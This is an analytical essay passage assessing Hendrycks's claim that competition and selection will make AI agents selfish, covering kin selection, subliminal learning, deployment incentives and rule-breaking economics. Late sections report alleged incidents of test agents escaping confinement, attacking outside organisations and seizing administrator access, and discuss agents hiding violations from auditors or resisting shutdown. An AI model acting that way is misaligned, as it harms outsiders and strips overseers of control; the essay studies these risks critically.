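Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in reproductive success, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is 0.5. If an animal has one fewer offspring because it helps a sibling have three more, *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than the cost of 1, so the behavior will spread. For a cousin, *r* is 0.125 and *rb* is 0.375, so the same sacrifice will not spread.

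Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards when he writes that kin selection happens only when "the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". Dividing both sides of the rule by *b* gives *r* > *c*/*b*, so the cost-benefit ratio has to be *smaller* than relatedness. In the sibling example, the ratio is one third and relatedness is 0.5. Under his wording, if the relatedness between AIs and people is zero, every costly act of help between them would satisfy the condition. He then draws the conclusion that the correct rule supports, so this looks like a slip in the wording.

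*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food items to a wall, and a robot that succeeded could keep the reward or give it to the other seven to share. The study combined five levels of relatedness (*r*), set by putting clones in the groups, with five cost-benefit ratios (*c*/*b*), and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations. Altruism evolved whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*. It almost disappeared among unrelated robots, even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit.

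In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that evolved with random partners helped even less often than chance would predict, so they were actively avoiding helping. The robots in both experiments had no memory of earlier encounters, so they couldn't return favors.

Biologists have rarely tested the rule in wild vertebrates that help raise each other's young. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) tested it in a small bird and found that helping lowers the helpers' own survival.

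The robot results support Hendrycks on an important point. When selection rewards individuals only for their own success and favors go unreturned, generosity toward strangers dies out, however little the giver loses. But the researchers chose what to reward. If they had scored each robot by the food it gave away, sharing would probably have spread among strangers too.

The same experiments count against another part of his argument. Hendrycks writes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that AIs will tend to be nepotistic because they have more kinship with one another. But relatedness (*r*) in Hamilton's rule measures how much more alike two individuals are than members of their population are on average, not how similar they are overall. Any two people share almost all their genes, yet *r* between strangers is about zero. Likewise, *r* between the unrelated robots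 was zero, even though they had identical bodies and the same type of neural network.

Kin selection could therefore lead an agent to favor its exact copies. Their relatedness, *r*, is 1, so selection favors any help that benefits the copy more than it harms the helper. But kin selection gives no reason for one company's agent to favor an unrelated agent from a rival company over a person. An agent might still decide to side with other AIs, but that would depend on its goals.

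An agent's relatedness to people, *r*, is zero or effectively zero, so kin selection will not lead it to help or harm them when doing so lowers its own fitness. Selection would favor either behavior only if it raised the agent's fitness.

### Selection between groups

Darwin noticed that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his noble nature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, he thought reward and punishment within a tribe could solve part of this puzzle, but he saw selection between tribes as the main source of human morality. He reasoned that a tribe with many such men would defeat most others.

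Hendrycks doubts that this process would protect people from AIs. It works only if the whole group does better than some of its members would on their own, so once people contribute nothing, groups made up entirely of AIs will beat mixed ones. He adds that competition between groups makes them vicious toward outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often cooperative within their own troop and merciless toward others.

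Like the argument about reciprocity, this one assumes that people have nothing left to contribute. If they do, both mechanisms may still work, so their failures aren't two independent reasons for concern. The groups that now use AI agents to compete are mostly companies and armies, which also contain people. Competition among these groups would favor agents that work well with their human colleagues, at least until those colleagues become a burden.

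The chimpanzees are a poor analogy for a conflict between AIs and people, because the outsiders they attack are other chimpanzees. The closer parallel would be one army's AIs showing no mercy to the other army's AIs. Hendrycks expects AIs to see one another as part of their group, but group selection alone doesn't imply that groups will separate humans from machines.

### Would wiser AIs be kinder?

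Some people hope that AIs will become more moral as they become more intelligent. Hendrycks cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that humans have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to people of other nations and races. To rely on AIs doing likewise, Hendrycks says, we would have to be confident of three things:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which are true.
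2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality will choose to act on it.

If we gave each of these a 70 percent chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all three are true would be about 34 percent.

Hendrycks is especially doubtful about the second. A powerful AI that wanted to maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill people or lie to them but do little for their wellbeing. An AI could also exclude humans from its social contract, as humans exclude cows from theirs.

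The pleasure-maximizing AI would be a catastrophe for humanity, but it wouldn't be selfish in the ordinary sense, because it would sacrifice people to an impartial principle and should be just as willing to sacrifice itself. It would be selfish only in the spreading sense, because there would be more AIs afterwards.

This part of the paper concerns how one agent would reason and whether it would act on its conclusions, so the argument here doesn't depend on evolution. Hendrycks makes a good case that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, but that is no reason to expect intelligence to produce selfishness.

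### Dispositions that people design

Kin selection, reciprocity and selection between groups can explain how helpful behavior arises without anyone intending it. But developers can deliberately train an agent to help people who will never repay it and who share none of its code, much as breeders have made dogs gentle.

In a plain-language summary of *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry takes an example from Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. Breeders have created a cow that wants to be eaten, and it comes to the table to recommend its best cuts. It gets nothing from the diners and isn't related to them. Boudry suggests that developers should likewise aim for AIs that never object when people switch them off.

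Training can instill the wrong disposition. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that pulled a drowning child from the Seine in 1908 and was given a steak. The dog rescued more children and got more steaks, until people realized it was pushing the children in. Still, he grants that an agent may cooperate because it has an altruistic disposition, and he thinks incentives, artificial consciences and institutions are more promising than the natural mechanisms. He worries more that less altruistic agents will outcompete the altruistic ones. Whether they will would depend on how AI agents actually compete, which can't be determined from Hamilton's rule or the comparison with ravens.

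### Verdict on the first premise

In the spreading sense, premise 1 is a claim about selection and almost certainly true, but it applies to the faithful assistant as much as to the parasite, so it gives little cause for alarm. In the ordinary sense, the premise is plausible for agents that copy themselves and compete unsupervised over many generations, but Hendrycks hasn't shown that it holds for agents whose copying people control. Those agents might still acquire selfish goals in training, but selection wouldn't explain them.

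He makes a stronger case that natural sources of cooperation will not reliably protect people from AIs that no longer need them. Kin selection never offered people any protection from AIs, and reciprocity would weaken as people lost bargaining power. People's safety would then depend on the agents' goals and on whether people could still correct them.

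## Why AI agents differ and what carries over between versions

Competition can change a population of AI agents only if the agents differ and later versions keep some of the differences. Hendrycks covers these two conditions in about a page. AI development meets them, but developers create most of the differences on purpose and choose much of what carries over.

### Who wants different agents

Hendrycks expects agents to multiply gradually as they become competent at particular tasks, partly because several agents can work in parallel. But a thousand copies of one agent could also work in parallel, so he needs further reasons for agents to differ.

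One reason AI agents differ is specialization. Someone who wants a personal assistant, for instance, will fine-tune a general model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Another is resilience. Farmers plant several varieties of a crop so that one disease can't destroy the harvest, and investors spread their money for much the same reason.

Hendrycks cites Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes, to show that a group can be more accurate than one system. If three agents each answer correctly 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right 78.4 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 percent when they always make the same mistakes. An owner who wants this extra accuracy therefore needs agents that differ.

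These are all reasons for somebody to want variety, and they would apply just as well if everyone chose once with full knowledge. Hendrycks adds a reason that sounds more like selection: a varied AI population will be more resilient and so tend to propagate more. But selection among individual agents doesn't create variety just because the population would benefit from it. Hendrycks accepts the general point, since a later section of his paper is titled "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species".

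Selection often uses up variety. When half of the agents in the hundred-firm example were loose, one round of competition raised their share from 50 to 70 percent. If 99 percent had already been loose, the same growth rates would have raised the share only to about 99.6 percent. Selection therefore needs a supply of new variants. In living cells, these come from copying errors, which occur at most about once per ten billion DNA letters in each generation. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't explain whether errors or designers will supply the variants in AI. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so designers seem the likelier source, along with the randomness of training.

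### Many products, few models

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent agents, found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the index's *Further Details*, only Chinese developers and the companies behind those three families run models of their own. Most other companies build software around somebody else's model to give it instructions and tools and coordinate its work. The survey covered only 30 agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, its criteria included a developer worth more than $1 billion, so it leaves out small projects, which may be more varied.

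Competition between products can't act on a trait they all share. If every base model flatters its users, customers can't switch to a product that doesn't until somebody writes instructions that suppress the flattery. When a developer replaces a base model, that one decision can change many products within days.

Products that run on the same model can still differ in their instructions, tools and permissions. For example, a deployer's instructions could include a strict or a loose rule about breaking the law. So these agents can vary in the trait that matters most to the 2023 argument.

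### What one version passes to the next

Since Hendrycks counts any similarity between successive versions as retention, many channels qualify, but they differ in how much they carry:

| Channel | What the developer does | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Most of the old model's behavior |
| Reuse | Trains a new model with old code, data or architecture | Traits that depend on the reused parts |
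| Distillation | Trains one model on another's outputs | Visible behavior, and sometimes traits that nobody can see in the outputs |
| Imitation | Copies what a successful rival does | Whatever the imitator can observe |

Agents could also take over some of this work. Hendrycks imagines AIs that design their successors, create training data for them, or adjust their own strategies and keep the ones that work. He doesn't think rapid progress would stop traits from carrying over, because more versions would appear in less time but each would still resemble the one before.

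Any resemblance between successive versions is enough for selection to have some effect, but the effects add up only if enough carries over. Suppose we score agents for looseness, with 0 for the developers' standard design. In each round, competition raises the average score of the agents in use by 10 points, and each new version then keeps a fixed share of its predecessor's score. If it keeps 90 percent, the average is 9 after one round and 17.1 after two, and eventually approaches 90. If it keeps 10 percent, the average is 1 after one round and levels off at about 1.1. Both populations meet Hendrycks's condition, but competition has little lasting effect on the second.

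### Directed changes, redesigns and borrowing

Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, it differs from typical biological evolution in ways that matter for predictions.

Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas engineers have some idea of what a change will do. Aircraft designs, for example, improved partly through trial and error and partly because people understood aerodynamics. The better engineers can predict the effects of their changes, the more they can improve a product before customers use it, and the less of the improvement is due to selection.

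Engineers can also replace an entire design, while biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. A redesign may remove traits that built up over many versions. But developers who start again often keep their old data and training methods, so some of those traits may carry over to the new model.

The third difference is that a company can borrow ideas from rivals or from products it abandoned years ago, whereas animals inherit mainly from their parents. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as the lineages become tangled. This seems too strong, since they note themselves that bacteria swap genes across lineages, and bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics by natural selection. But borrowing does change what we should expect, because a company can copy the feature that made a rival successful without copying the rival's bad habits, provided it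 can tell them apart. If it instead trains its model on the rival's outputs, it may copy the bad habits along with the useful feature.

These differences make it harder for AI agents to meet the stricter conditions that Hendrycks adopts from Godfrey-Smith, which require that retention not be biased in one direction. Hendrycks repeats this requirement in his appendix and points to a table of examples meant to meet it. The entry for AI agents lists their ability to build on earlier versions, learn from other AIs, and store and transfer information. None of these abilities rules out bias, and deliberate design is a source of it.

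The looseness scores leveled off because of such a bias, since the developers pulled each version back toward their standard. Without that pull, the average would have risen by 10 points each round. If the developers had instead made each new version 10 points looser than its predecessor, the average would have risen by 20 points each round.

Godfrey-Smith's conditions are sufficient for evolution by natural selection but not necessary, so selection can still operate when retention is biased. But to predict the direction of change, we then need to know both which agents win customers and how designers are changing the agents, which depends on the designers' incentives.

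### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence on how models change as people adapt them comes from models that people share and fine-tune on Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed 1.86 million of these models and traced family trees among them. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations, while some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

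The researchers compared the models' metadata, labels that include license, languages and task. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as one would expect if traits carry over. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 labels and each of its two children changes two of them at random. Each child differs from the parent in two labels, but the children usually differ from each other in four. If both children instead make the same two changes, such as a switch to English and a new license, they will be identical but still differ from the parent in two labels. The Hugging Face pattern therefore suggests that children tend to change in the same direction.

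Licenses changed in about 15 percent of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. The 20 most common licenses can be ranked so that 84 percent of the changes among them go in the same direction. The license for Google's Gemma models, for example, requires any derivative to carry its terms, but the licenses that most often replace it have no such rule. Tasks changed in 23 percent of pairs, the languages narrowed toward English, and a child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

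Laufer and colleagues measured differences between parent models and their children, which belong to the transmission term in the Price equation. They suggest that "environmental pressures" drive these trends, which sounds like selection, but the changes occur before anyone has chosen between a child and its rivals. They happen when somebody fine-tunes a model and attaches a different license, or uses software that fills in the labels. The results are good evidence of biased retention, but they don't show which variants spread.

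They also don't show how the models behave, since a model with a new license may act exactly like its parent. Automatic labeling could make siblings look more alike than they are, and about 30 percent of the derivative models have documentation that mentions automatic generation. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found no ancestry information for over 60 percent of the models on the platform.

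### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A developer who adapts a model can try to choose which traits to keep. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that models can also pass on traits through data that appear unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

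The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, student models were trained on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model that favored cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3 percent of the time. Another student, which could change only through a very small add-on called a low-rank adapter, did so 87 percent of the time.

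Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on such adapters (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation). Feng and colleagues found that training without an adapter can also produce the effect, but needs far more data. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can be fragile. One student model named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model.

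Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs makes it more like the teacher in general, including in ways unrelated to numbers. They found no transfer between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two families of openly available models.

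This limit now looks like a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment many times on small models and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows what share of students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control did, and how far those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

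| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four shares are well above chance, but transfer between unrelated models is usually slight. Many of the strongest cases came after long training that also made the student models worse at modeling language.

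Transfer is more robust when students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a form of distillation that developers increasingly use. With this method, Tang and colleagues passed on a liking for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the effect shrank sharply when they excluded the probabilities for animal names, so it is less mysterious than transfer through number lists.

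Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student built on a different base model gained nothing. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. A process like this could preserve old variants and create new ones without anyone choosing either.

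The researchers planted these traits, but a company that trains each model on the outputs of the last could pass on a trait it never wanted and can't find by reading the data. Of all the channels, this one offers the best evidence that traits can carry over without anyone choosing to keep them. This transmission works best within one developer's line of models, where versions are most likely to share a starting point.

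### Goblins

Something similar has happened in commercial models, though with a visible trait. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to put goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Its use of the word "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. The company had trained this personality with a reward for playful language that happened to favor answers mentioning such creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside the personality. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did with the personality turned off.

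By OpenAI's account, reusing a model's outputs can create a feedback loop in which training rewards answers that mention goblins, the model produces more of them, and some of those become training data. The loop has variation, retention and differential spread, so it is natural selection in the minimal sense, but it took place inside one company and required no competition with rivals. OpenAI chose the reward but did not intend it to promote goblins. Once it knew the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

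### Change can accumulate in any direction

Premise 2, that agents will differ, is true, and the incentives of developers, deployers and users are enough to support it. Premise 3, that later agents will resemble earlier ones, is also true. Incentives support it too, because reusing earlier work saves money. It would hold to some extent even if nobody wanted the resemblance, because training can preserve traits by accident. Premise 3 still doesn't depend on selection, since a developer with no competitors could pass on an unwanted trait in the same way.

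If both premises hold, small changes can accumulate over many versions until agents behave quite differently from the original ones. But the same channels could pass on honesty just as well as deception. Which trait accumulates depends on what developers train into each version and which agents people adopt.

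## Competition and the loosening of constraints

The fourth premise is that competition will lead firms to hand over more decisions to AI agents and check them less, and that agents with weaker constraints will beat stricter ones. In the less optimistic story both happen together, but either can happen without the other. A company could let an agent run its entire purchasing department under the rule "never break the law". Another could use a loosely constrained agent and have a manager approve every step. A strict agent may even get more freedom, because its owner has less to fear from leaving it alone.

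### Why people check less

Suppose a manager spends $5 of time reading each email that an agent drafts, and one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost the company $200. Reading an email prevents $2 in losses on average, less than the reading costs, so the manager does better to stop. This would be true for a monopolist too, but competition makes stopping more urgent because rivals who have stopped reading have lower costs.

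The executive in the less optimistic story checks less after months without an error. An agent that made mistakes in 1 percent of its tasks would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 in a row without one, so a record of 300 clean tasks is decent evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. That is good enough for emails but not nearly good enough for bank transfers if a mistake costs $1 million, since a 1 percent error rate would cost $10,000 per transfer on average. A manager with foresight would therefore stop checking some tasks, and a careless one would stop checking too many. Neither has much reason to count mistakes that only hurt other people.

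Users of coding agents approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have changed how they oversee the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in, rather than simply overseeing it less.

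### When breaking the rules pays

According to the argument, loose agents have an advantage because they have more options. An agent that can break the law may rarely do so, but it will do better than a strict agent whenever a violation would be profitable and go unnoticed. Hendrycks's longer version of the loose rule includes the instruction to "risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits".

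That version compares the fine with the profit but leaves out the odds of paying it. Let *g* be what the deployer gains from a violation, *p* the probability of detection, and *F* the full penalty on detection, including fines, damages and lost business. On average, the deployer gains from the violation when

*g* > *p* × *F*

Suppose *g* is $2 million and *p* is 10 percent. If *F* is $15 million, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, and the deployer comes out $500,000 ahead. If *F* is $25 million, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and the deployer loses $500,000. The break-even penalty is *g*/*p*, or $20 million.

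Extra options help only if the agent uses them at the right times. If an agent facing the $25 million penalty wrongly puts the probability of detection at 5 percent, it calculates an expected penalty of $1.25 million and breaks the law. Each violation loses its owner $500,000 on average, a loss that a strict agent would have avoided.

Repetition can also make violations much less profitable. Agents often perform the same task many times and leave detailed logs. Suppose an agent gains $20 million from ten violations, each with a 10 percent chance of being detected and a $15 million penalty, and that anyone who detects one will find the other nine in the logs. The chance that at least one is detected is about 65 percent, and the total penalty is then $150 million, so the expected penalty is about $98 million. If investigators had to discover each violation separately, the expected penalty would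 be only $15 million, which is less than the gain.

Large penalties, however, do little to deter firms with few assets. A company with $12 million in assets can't pay more than that, so with a 10 percent chance of detection, its expected penalty is at most $1.2 million. It gains from the $2 million violation even if the fine is $1 billion. We should therefore expect to find loosely constrained agents in such firms.

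Hendrycks writes that agents with weaker constraints "will generally outperform" those with stronger ones. The inequality supports only the narrower claim that they will do so where violations are lucrative, hard to detect or lightly punished. The inequality also concerns incentives, and would hold even if every deployer chose an agent once and never saw a competitor's results.

### Ruthless toward whom?

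Most of the gains from rule-breaking come at the expense of outsiders. Hendrycks's examples are the theft of trade secrets and the deception of regulators. He expects a business that gets away with either to do better than competitors whose principles forbid it. The owner of such a business might well want a ruthless agent, but wouldn't want one that stole from the business, lied about its results or resisted being switched off.

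An agent can even become more willing to break the law while becoming less selfish. If it follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", it is still following a rule that its owner chose. To profit from that rule, the owner has to trust the agent to break only the laws the owner wants broken, share the proceeds and keep quiet. The owner therefore needs at least as much loyalty from this agent as from a law-abiding one.

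Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about fighting dogs, which people have bred to be vicious to other animals and to people other than their owner. They write that if an army selects AIs for lethality, those AIs will be domesticated in the technical sense, because people control which ones get copied, but they won't be safe. They add that some fighting dogs endanger their owners too.

That last observation suggests that the traits overlap. A company that trains an agent to hide violations from regulators may also make it more likely to hide things from the company's own auditors. A single cause, such as excessive zeal in finishing a task, may also lead an agent to harm both its owners and outsiders. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November 2026,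 OpenAI's experimental agents attacked outside organizations and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Still, such spillover is a hypothesis about training. Competition gives owners a reason to want agents that are ruthless on their behalf, but an equally strong reason to get rid of agents that act against them.

### Cowen's objections

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, Tyler Cowen asks for a model that includes the idea that people will, at least for a while, spread the AIs that please them. They were already choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Cowen doubts that many people want a ruthless assistant, since he doesn't look for ruthlessness in the people he hires. He allows that this depends on the context, and asks whether it will be "the finance bots who will end the world".

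This is a good objection to the idea that competition favors agents that betray their users. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos making the same point, that a system that didn't do what we want would "soon die out". But the objection is weaker where the agent harms outsiders. A landlord may be pleased with an agent that bluffs tenants into paying more, and the tenants have no say in whether the landlord renews the subscription. Users can also be pleased with an agent because it has misled them.

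Cowen's second idea is that people can discipline AIs with contracts. Economists study how a "principal" can get good work from an "agent" whose effort is hard to observe. Suppose a project will earn $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 80 percent if the agent works hard and 40 percent if it doesn't, and hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $10. The principal can sell the project to the agent for $65. An agent that works hard then expects to make $5 ($80 minus $10 minus $65), while one that shirks expects to lose $25 ($40 minus $65), so the agent will work hard even if nobody is watching.

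This solution requires an agent that doesn't mind risk, because the agent will lose its $65 whenever the project fails. Cowen notes that agents that dislike risk will shirk somewhat under the best available contract, but often still do a fair amount of work. He says people may stop investing in agents if they shirk altogether.

Contracts of this kind work only if the AI values what the principal can offer and can't take it without the principal's consent. They also don't protect outsiders. An agent that keeps all the proceeds of a project has an incentive to make it succeed, even by cheating customers. To prevent that, somebody has to penalize the agent or its deployer for the harm, so deterrence again depends on *p* and *F*.

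Cowen also complains that the paper relies on odd anecdotes, such as the dog that pushed children into the Seine, instead of explaining which assistants people will choose to invest in, as an economist would expect. He is right that this explanation matters. Even in the one-line model above, the result can go either way depending on the gain, the penalty and the odds of detection, and Hendrycks estimates none of them.

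### A 10 percent risk or certain defeat

Hendrycks uses a hypothetical war to make his most forceful case that competition could lead people to hand control to AI. Decision-makers believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them. If they refrain while their opponents go ahead, they are certain to lose the war. He thinks rational leaders may take the risk, even though it could end in human extinction.

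Whether they should depends on how much worse a loss of control would be than defeat, and on what the opponent does. Suppose that evenly matched sides each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and that a side which delegates alone always wins. Each side that delegates adds a separate 10 percent risk of losing control, which harms both countries and makes the result of the war irrelevant. If we count defeat as a loss of 1 and loss of control as a loss of 4, each country faces these expected losses:

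| | Opponent restrains its AIs | Opponent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains its AIs** | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| **Country delegates** | 0.40 | 1.17 |

A country that restrains its AIs while the opponent delegates gets the worst result, because it loses the war and also bears the opponent's 10 percent risk. Whatever the opponent does, each country loses less by delegating. If both delegate, each has an expected loss of 1.17, compared with 0.50 if both restrain their AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each choose sensibly get a result that is worse for both.

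The choice to delegate depends heavily on how much worse loss of control is than defeat. If it is ten times as bad, a country that delegates raises its expected loss from 0.50 to 1.00 when its opponent holds back, and from 1.90 to about 2.31 when its opponent delegates, so both countries should hold back. Under these assumptions, the temptation to delegate disappears once leaders think loss of control is about five and a half times as bad as defeat. Leaders who believed loss of control could cause human extinction might well judge it that bad, but Hendrycks points out that people at war often see defeat as the end of everything.

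In this example, two governments each make one choice, and both know the risk, so nothing evolves. Its support for the claim about delegation rests on incentives alone. It also suggests a remedy that could work immediately, an agreement to hold back that each side can verify. It doesn't show that less obedient weapons would win, since an army wants its weapons to follow orders as well as to be dangerous to the enemy.

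### From Deep Blue to ChatGPT

Hendrycks also argues from history that the most successful AI systems have had fewer and fewer safety properties. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned by playing against itself, and within hours it was better than typical human players. It could also master other games, but nobody could read its reasons for a move. Large language models then learned skills that their developers had neither planned nor expected. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks observes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

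Developers accepted a loss of transparency to get better performance, but transparency isn't a constraint on behavior. Deep Blue was harmless mainly because it could only play chess. It had no way to lie, so it wasn't obeying the rule "never lie". A modern language model can be given such a rule and may follow it most of the time. The bomb instructions show that OpenAI's constraints were easy to get around, but OpenAI had tried to add them, which suggests that competition doesn't only remove constraints.

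The history doesn't show that competition caused the change either. Rule-based programs couldn't reliably write an essay or recognize a face, so a single developer with no rivals would also have switched to deep learning. Showing that competition loosens constraints would require comparing systems of similar ability to see whether the less constrained ones won more users. The trend from chess programs to chatbots doesn't allow that comparison, because ability changed too.

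### Aircraft and reactors

Other dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in 20 years, and he recommends that governments regulate AI in a similar way. Boudry and Friederich take aviation to show that a competitive market doesn't have to erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive safely, regulators set standards, and airlines can be sued for failures. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security lapses, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

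Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear energy. Early critics predicted that providers would compete to build cheap reactors quickly and neglect safety. Instead, reactors became safer over the decades, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents. Some analysts think the safety rules have become excessive.

Both cases fit the inequality. A plane crash is almost impossible to hide and can destroy the airline, so *p* and *F* are both high. Airlines also have an unusual reason to be careful, because the people at risk are their customers. When an AI agent cheats outsiders, its customers may benefit, so consumer choice offers much less protection. Reactors are a better parallel here, since an accident endangers people who never bought the electricity. But those people rely mainly on regulators, and many reactors belong to state companies or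 protected utilities that face little competition. Nuclear safety is therefore good evidence that strict rules work, but weaker evidence that they last under intense competition.

Boudry and Friederich admit two further differences between AI and technologies such as planes and reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can design rules around them, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list the possible failures in advance. AI systems are also opaque, whereas engineers understand how planes and reactors work.

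They reply that neither difference makes selection favor selfishness. A system with many uses has to pass many kinds of tests, and each test gives people a chance to select against bad behavior. As for opacity, farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of their experiments produced poisonous potatoes, but people still chose which plants to grow.

That is a fair reply to the question of whether agents will acquire a drive to survive, but it is less reassuring about constraints. If regulators can't anticipate a violation, or can't tell from an agent's workings why it acted as it did, they are less likely to detect the violation. A loosely constrained agent is then profitable for its deployer more often, even if it has no selfish drives.

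### Testing and penalties since 2025

Recent evidence on safety testing is mixed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That month, it also revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

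This is close to what the fourth premise predicts. OpenAI acted entirely in anticipation, announcing how it might respond to a competitor before any competitor had forced it to. But a month later Anthropic, one of its main rivals, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, though it hadn't established that the model required them. So competition hasn't pushed every leading developer in the same direction at once.

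The Hugging Face incident led to stronger allegations about checking. In a lawsuit, the California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have been confined to a test environment. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

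If a court accepts this account, it will be good evidence that a leading developer cut back on oversight to save time, but not that customers prefer agents with fewer constraints. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and tests models. The constraints were therefore weakest where no customer was choosing between agents. Looser supervision would have saved OpenAI time and effort even if no one profited from the break-in itself.

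The lawsuit also shows how the law can change the calculation. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law limits civil penalties to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Reaching the $20 million break-even penalty in the earlier example would take 8,000 violations. But the state is also asking for an injunction, which could cost OpenAI far more than a fine if it slowed development.

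The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also examining OpenAI and Anthropic, Walker (2026) reported on September 30 in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. About two weeks later, the FTC issued subpoenas (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). It wants internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026).

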